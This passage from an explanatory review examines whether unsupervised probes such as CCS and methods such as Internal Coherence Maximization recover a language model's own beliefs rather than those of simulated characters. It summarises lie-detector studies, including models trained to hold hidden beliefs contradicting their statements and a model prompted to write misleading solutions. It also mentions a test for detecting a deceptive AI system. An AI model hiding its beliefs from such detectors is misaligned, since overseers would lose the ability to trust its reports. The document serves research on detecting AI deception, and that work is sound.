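- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, covers compounds as well as atoms, and gives the same value to sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
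- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for one subject and "false" for another does not qualify.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Uniformity gives another reason to reject a feature that matches the truth on some topics and reverses it on others. Accuracy rules out the beliefs of a character who is wrong about well-known facts, but not those of a character who is right about everything people can check and wrong about the rest. The second character's beliefs can also be coherent and uniform.

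The condition of use addresses this case more directly. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing them, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information that the language model does not use as a belief.

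To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, the representation seems to work like a belief. They caution that such tests are difficult because researchers do not know how a model combines its beliefs with other information.

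Simulated characters complicate the test further. When a model predicts what Alice will write, it may use a representation of Alice's beliefs in this way. The researcher would therefore need to test the same representation on tasks that don't involve Alice.

### Whether the model's own beliefs stand out

A defender of consistency methods can accept that other people's beliefs pass the test and still expect training to find the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations. The rules for compounds exclude many features based on words, formatting patterns and reversed topics. The model's own beliefs could well be the most prominent of the consistent features that remain, since the model might use them on almost any text but need Alice's beliefs only when Alice is relevant.

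Some of the evidence fits this view. Unsupervised methods often do well on ordinary prompts, and the instruction-trained T5 was harder to distract than the original. The researchers' failed search for political beliefs also suggests that CCS doesn't always find simulated beliefs easily. Canavan and colleagues used only pretrained models, so their results don't show whether further training makes a model's own beliefs more prominent.

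One commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' work argued that a model needs this further training to have beliefs of its own. In the commenter's view, a model trained only to predict human text simulates people, though it may represent an average of human opinion. If the commenter is right, the defender's reply could apply only to models that later training has given a fairly stable character.

The LIAR results are evidence against the defender's view, because political stance was more prominent than factual correctness even though the prompt described no character and asked about correctness. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised methods on Chinchilla did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. If the model's own beliefs were reliably the most prominent feature, those instructions should have made little difference.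 *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that truth has no uniquely accurate direction, since more than 20 perpendicular probes were about as accurate as the one from CCS on most datasets.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three language models to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. It collected 8,916 responses and tested whether eight existing probes flagged the falsehoods or followed the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers were given under the same persona prompt. This suggests that a persona can change what a probe reads even when its designer wants it to track the facts.

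*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) studied 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. In a comparison group of 31 other models that lied because a prompt led them to, all four lie detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. But a detector that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection favoured beliefs visible in that reasoning.

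Neither study tested probes trained on the rules for compound statements. Still, if existing probes fail to track a model's beliefs under these conditions, a designer should not assume that consistency alone will recover those beliefs.

A direct test would use a character who reasons correctly but whose beliefs differ from the facts on half of the atoms. It would train a probe with the rules for compounds on prompts that mention the character, then check whether the probe's values on the disputed atoms match the facts or the character's beliefs. Varying the amount of detail about the character in the prompt would show how easily the result changes. The test would be most informative on atoms that the model reliably gets right when the character is absent, since an error could otherwise come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

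## Adding information that settles the atomic propositions

If the consistency rules leave several candidates, the designer needs information about the atoms to choose between them. The most direct kind is a label giving an atom's truth value, which rules out every candidate that assigns that atom a different value. When all 2^100 valuations of 100 independent atoms are candidates, each label halves the number remaining, so the designer needs all 100 labels.

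Far fewer labels could be enough if the language model represents only a few consistent features, such as its own beliefs and those of some typical people. The designer then has to choose among those features, each of which assigns an answer to all 100 questions.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose K features pass the constraints. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of remaining features, so the designer needs at least log₂ K labels, or three for eight features. Three are enough only if each question splits the remaining features evenly. If just one feature differs from the others on each question, the designer may need seven labels. The designer can find good questions without labels by computing every feature's predictions from the activations.

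With random questions, the number depends on how often the features disagree. If two features agree on 90% of questions, the chance that n random questions include no disagreement is 0.9^n. This is 5.2% for 28 questions and 4.7% for 29, so the designer needs 29 labels for a 95% chance of telling the features apart. The table extends the calculation to features that are more alike and to larger numbers of rivals:

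| Rivals to the correct feature | Agreement of each with the correct feature | Random labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 99% | 299 |
| 7 | 90% | 47 |
| 1,023 | 90% | 95 |

Excluding 1,023 rivals takes roughly three times as many labels as excluding one, while raising a rival's agreement with truth from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of labels by ten. Excluding one rival with 99% agreement can therefore take more labels than excluding 1,023 rivals with 90% agreement.

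These figures hold if every label is correct. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a single question on which two features disagree identifies the right feature 90% of the time, and a majority over three such questions identifies it about 97% of the time.

A larger problem is that the questions people can label are not a random sample. Suppose the rival feature is what well-informed people believe. It agrees with truth on every question they answer correctly, so no number of labels on those questions would separate the two. The features differ only where people are unsure or mistaken, and if people label questions on which they are confidently mistaken, those labels favour the rival. This may be part of why Canavan and colleagues got mixed results from adding easy labelled questions to unsupervised methods.

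The designer therefore needs answers that don't depend on what people currently believe. Some questions get a reliable answer later, such as whether a drug will succeed in a trial that is still running. Others have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. Relations of meaning can also replace some labels. But these sources help only if the rival feature also gives wrong answers to these kinds of questions.

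### Whether there are few candidates or many

Collin Burns, the CCS paper's first author, argued in 2022 that language models will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. On a typical question, it might help a model to represent whether an answer is correct and whether a person would think it correct, but rarely what Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns expected that identifying the model's own beliefs among these features would take one to three bits of information. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

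To list the candidates, he suggested training a series of low-loss probes, each with answers uncorrelated with those of the earlier probes. Requiring zero correlation seems too strict. Two features that agree on 90% of questions have a correlation of 0.8 if each answers "Yes" half the time, so the search would skip the rivals that are hardest to exclude. Requiring perpendicular weights would not work either, since Roger found more than 20 perpendicular probes with about the same accuracy. It might be better to require each new probe to disagree with the earlier ones on some minimum number of questions.

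Burns also proposed a way to choose between two candidate features without labels. On a question that no person can answer, a feature for what people would say should be near 0.5, while a more knowledgeable model's own belief should be near 0 or 1. The designer only has to know that the question is too hard for people. The confidence term in CCS already favors credences near 0 or 1. But the test selects for confidence, so it would not exclude the beliefs of a character who is sure of a wrong theory. Burns also sketched a more speculative test for a feature that represents what a deceptive AI system would say. It assumes that such a system would have to keep track of when it was lying.

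Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of many groups and individuals to be useful for predicting text, so they reject the premise that the candidates are few. In their online post about the paper, they add that the simulated agents need not be human. A very capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about one important point, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Only a label on that point could exclude the agent's beliefs. They also suspect that some features appear only with particular prompts, so a list made with one prompt would be incomplete if they are right.

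Commenters on Burns's argument disagreed about what counts as a feature. One described activations with a separate dimension for each fact, where negating a fact reverses the sign along its dimension. With d dimensions, there are 2^d ways to choose which sign means "true" for each fact, and each gives a direction that satisfies the constraint on contrast pairs. Another commenter replied that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can compute. The first answered that by "feature" he meant any direction in the activations with a low CCS loss.

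The number of directions matters when training a probe, because training can settle on a direction the model never uses. But if the model's own features are much more prominent than other directions, counting only those features may better reflect what happens in practice. For a model with 8 billion parameters and one consistent feature per parameter, identifying the truth feature would take at least 33 labels. If each of the other features agreed with truth on at most 90% of questions, 245 random labels would be enough.

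So even billions of features would not defeat the approach by their number alone. Farquhar and colleagues have a stronger argument about features that match truth on everything people can check, since one such feature is enough to cause trouble. Neither side has counted the features in a real model. Burns presented his view as hypotheses, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their doubts are conceptual and that they have no solid evidence against it.

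### Internal Coherence Maximization

The model's own predictions are another source of information about the atoms. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses a pretrained model's output probabilities instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels with a high score, where the score is

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled examples) − I

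Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, I counts the inconsistencies between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the sum and I. The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the algorithm puts the other examples and their labels into the prompt and takes the log of the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ. If three labels each get 0.9, the sum is 3 × log 0.9 = −0.32. If each gets 0.5, it is −2.08, so the first set scores higher.

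Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. The formula counts each inconsistent pair in both orders, so it subtracts 2 points. A fall of only 4% in the probability of one label would cost about as much. Consistency thus has little weight in the score, and the researchers found that maximising the score alone left many inconsistencies. The search therefore repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, such as eight.
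2. Pick another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that share a consistency rule with a labelled one. The search can also return to a labelled example, so it can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give this example the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If two labels conflict, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
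5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines during the search.

The temperature lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. In a test on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately, so the model's predictions must have corrected many of those labels.

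Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | Benchmark labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
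| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the helpfulness task, the first column uses ordinary human labels from one annotator per example, and ICM outperformed them. On the other tasks, ICM came within about one point of training on the correct labels. CCS scored only 53% on the helpfulness task. Comparing CCS with ICM doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because CCS trains a linear probe while ICM produces labels for fine-tuning the language model.

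The blog task also shows that labels can be perfectly consistent and still often wrong. The only rule was that two posts in a pair cannot each be more likely than the other to be by a man. Five human annotators never broke this rule, but they were right on just 60% of the test examples. For n pairs of posts, 2^n labelings satisfy the rule. ICM followed the same rule and led to about 80% accuracy, so its advantage must have come from the pretrained model's predictions.

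Without the consistency rules, ICM's best result often stayed the same, but results varied more from run to run. Relying on the pretrained model's predictions also limits what ICM can find. In the test with poems about the sun, labels ranking every poem that mentioned the sun higher would have been perfectly consistent, but the model's predictions did not favour them. A few labelled pairs might well have revealed the pattern.

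Anthropic's researchers also used ICM to train chat assistants. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant trained this way from the Haiku 3.5 base model outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants performed about equally on average, but the one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

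With 5,000 training comparisons and Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels still gave better results on average than ICM in tests of the reward models, which score responses during this kind of training. On two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were near chance, the one trained on these human labels reached 66%.

### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* uses "coherence" in its other sense, for the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers:

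log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ given y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ given y₁ and y₂) + …

Suppose a pretrained model gives these probabilities to the four valuations of A (Canberra is the capital of Australia) and B (penguins can fly):

| A | B | Probability | Coherence of the answers, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | −2.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | −5.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −3.64 |

All four rows satisfy the truth tables. Their probabilities are also probabilistically coherent, as any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 would be. The second row is chosen only because it has the highest probability under this model's prior, meaning the probabilities the model assigns before seeing any labels for the task. If another model had the probabilities of the second and third rows swapped, the third would be chosen, although it is wrong about both atoms.

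The negative of the coherence is a description length, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the answers to someone who has the same prior. This relates the prior to the earlier label counts. If all valuations of 100 atoms are equally probable, communicating the correct one takes 100 bits. If the atoms are independent under the prior and the correct answer to each has probability 0.9, it takes about 15 bits, so the prior supplies the other 85 or so.

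Regularisation means penalising complicated solutions so that a method does not fit a small set of labels too closely. Here, the method looks for answers that match N randomly chosen labelled questions, with a penalty that grows with the description length of the full set of answers. If the correct answers have a description length of L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy over all the questions is at least

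1 − √([4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)] / N)

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 73% accuracy when L is 15, but only 36% when L is 100. The guarantee is very loose, since 100 labels would settle 100 atoms outright, but it shows how a good prior can reduce the number of labels needed.

The paper also proves that, for a particular worst-case bound, the best prior is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers. It argues that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. It acknowledges that a method with the best worst-case bound need not be the best in practice, and that the researchers did not compare theirs with other kinds of regularisation. The paper offers only a conjecture about why the approach also works without a separate term for accuracy on labelled questions, as in ICM.

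ICM's score is slightly different because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. This can change which labels score highest, as a variation on one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose 4% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else chooses one of two other options for burgers and one of two for fries, with all four combinations equally common. "Mayonnaise on both" has a coherence of log₂ 0.04 ≈ −4.6, compared with −2.1 for each of the other combinations. But its mutual predictability is 0, the highest possible, because each answer makes the other certain, while each of the other combinations scores −2.

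Mutual predictability can therefore favour labels that strongly support one another, even if the model assigns the whole set a low probability. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs could have this structure. In response to the objection that coherence would select such beliefs, the paper argues that pretraining makes answers that contradict known facts improbable. This argument supports coherence as the paper defines it better than it supports ICM's score. The paper also leaves open whether the prior is enough to single out one set of answers.

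Their experiments give some support to the idea that coherence tracks truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest and deliberately misleading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, then scored the solutions with a small model (0.6 billion parameters). When the small model scored each solution separately, it gave higher probabilities to the misleading ones. The honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how much related solutions raised one another's probability. GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions because it was prompted to, so the result may not carry over to a model that has learned to deceive.

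In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly resampled a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 100 mathematics questions, each time conditioning on its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on average after 40 rounds. The highest accuracy in each run averaged 45.9%. Some of the gap between the final and highest accuracy comes from picking the best of 40 noisy results, but the researchers also warn that too much optimisation for coherence can make the answers worse. They recommend stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires some way to measure accuracy.

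The main drawback of a pretrained prior for a probe designer is that it comes largely from human text. Burns and colleagues avoided using model outputs in CCS because those outputs mostly predict what people would say, but ICM uses them. Its results on blog posts and TruthfulQA suggest that the prior can do better than individual annotators and avoid common misconceptions, but the researchers already had the correct answers for both. On questions that people get wrong or cannot answer, the most probable set of labels may just be what people believe. A designer could still compare ICM's labels with a probe's answers and prioritize finding reliable answers to the questions on which they disagree.
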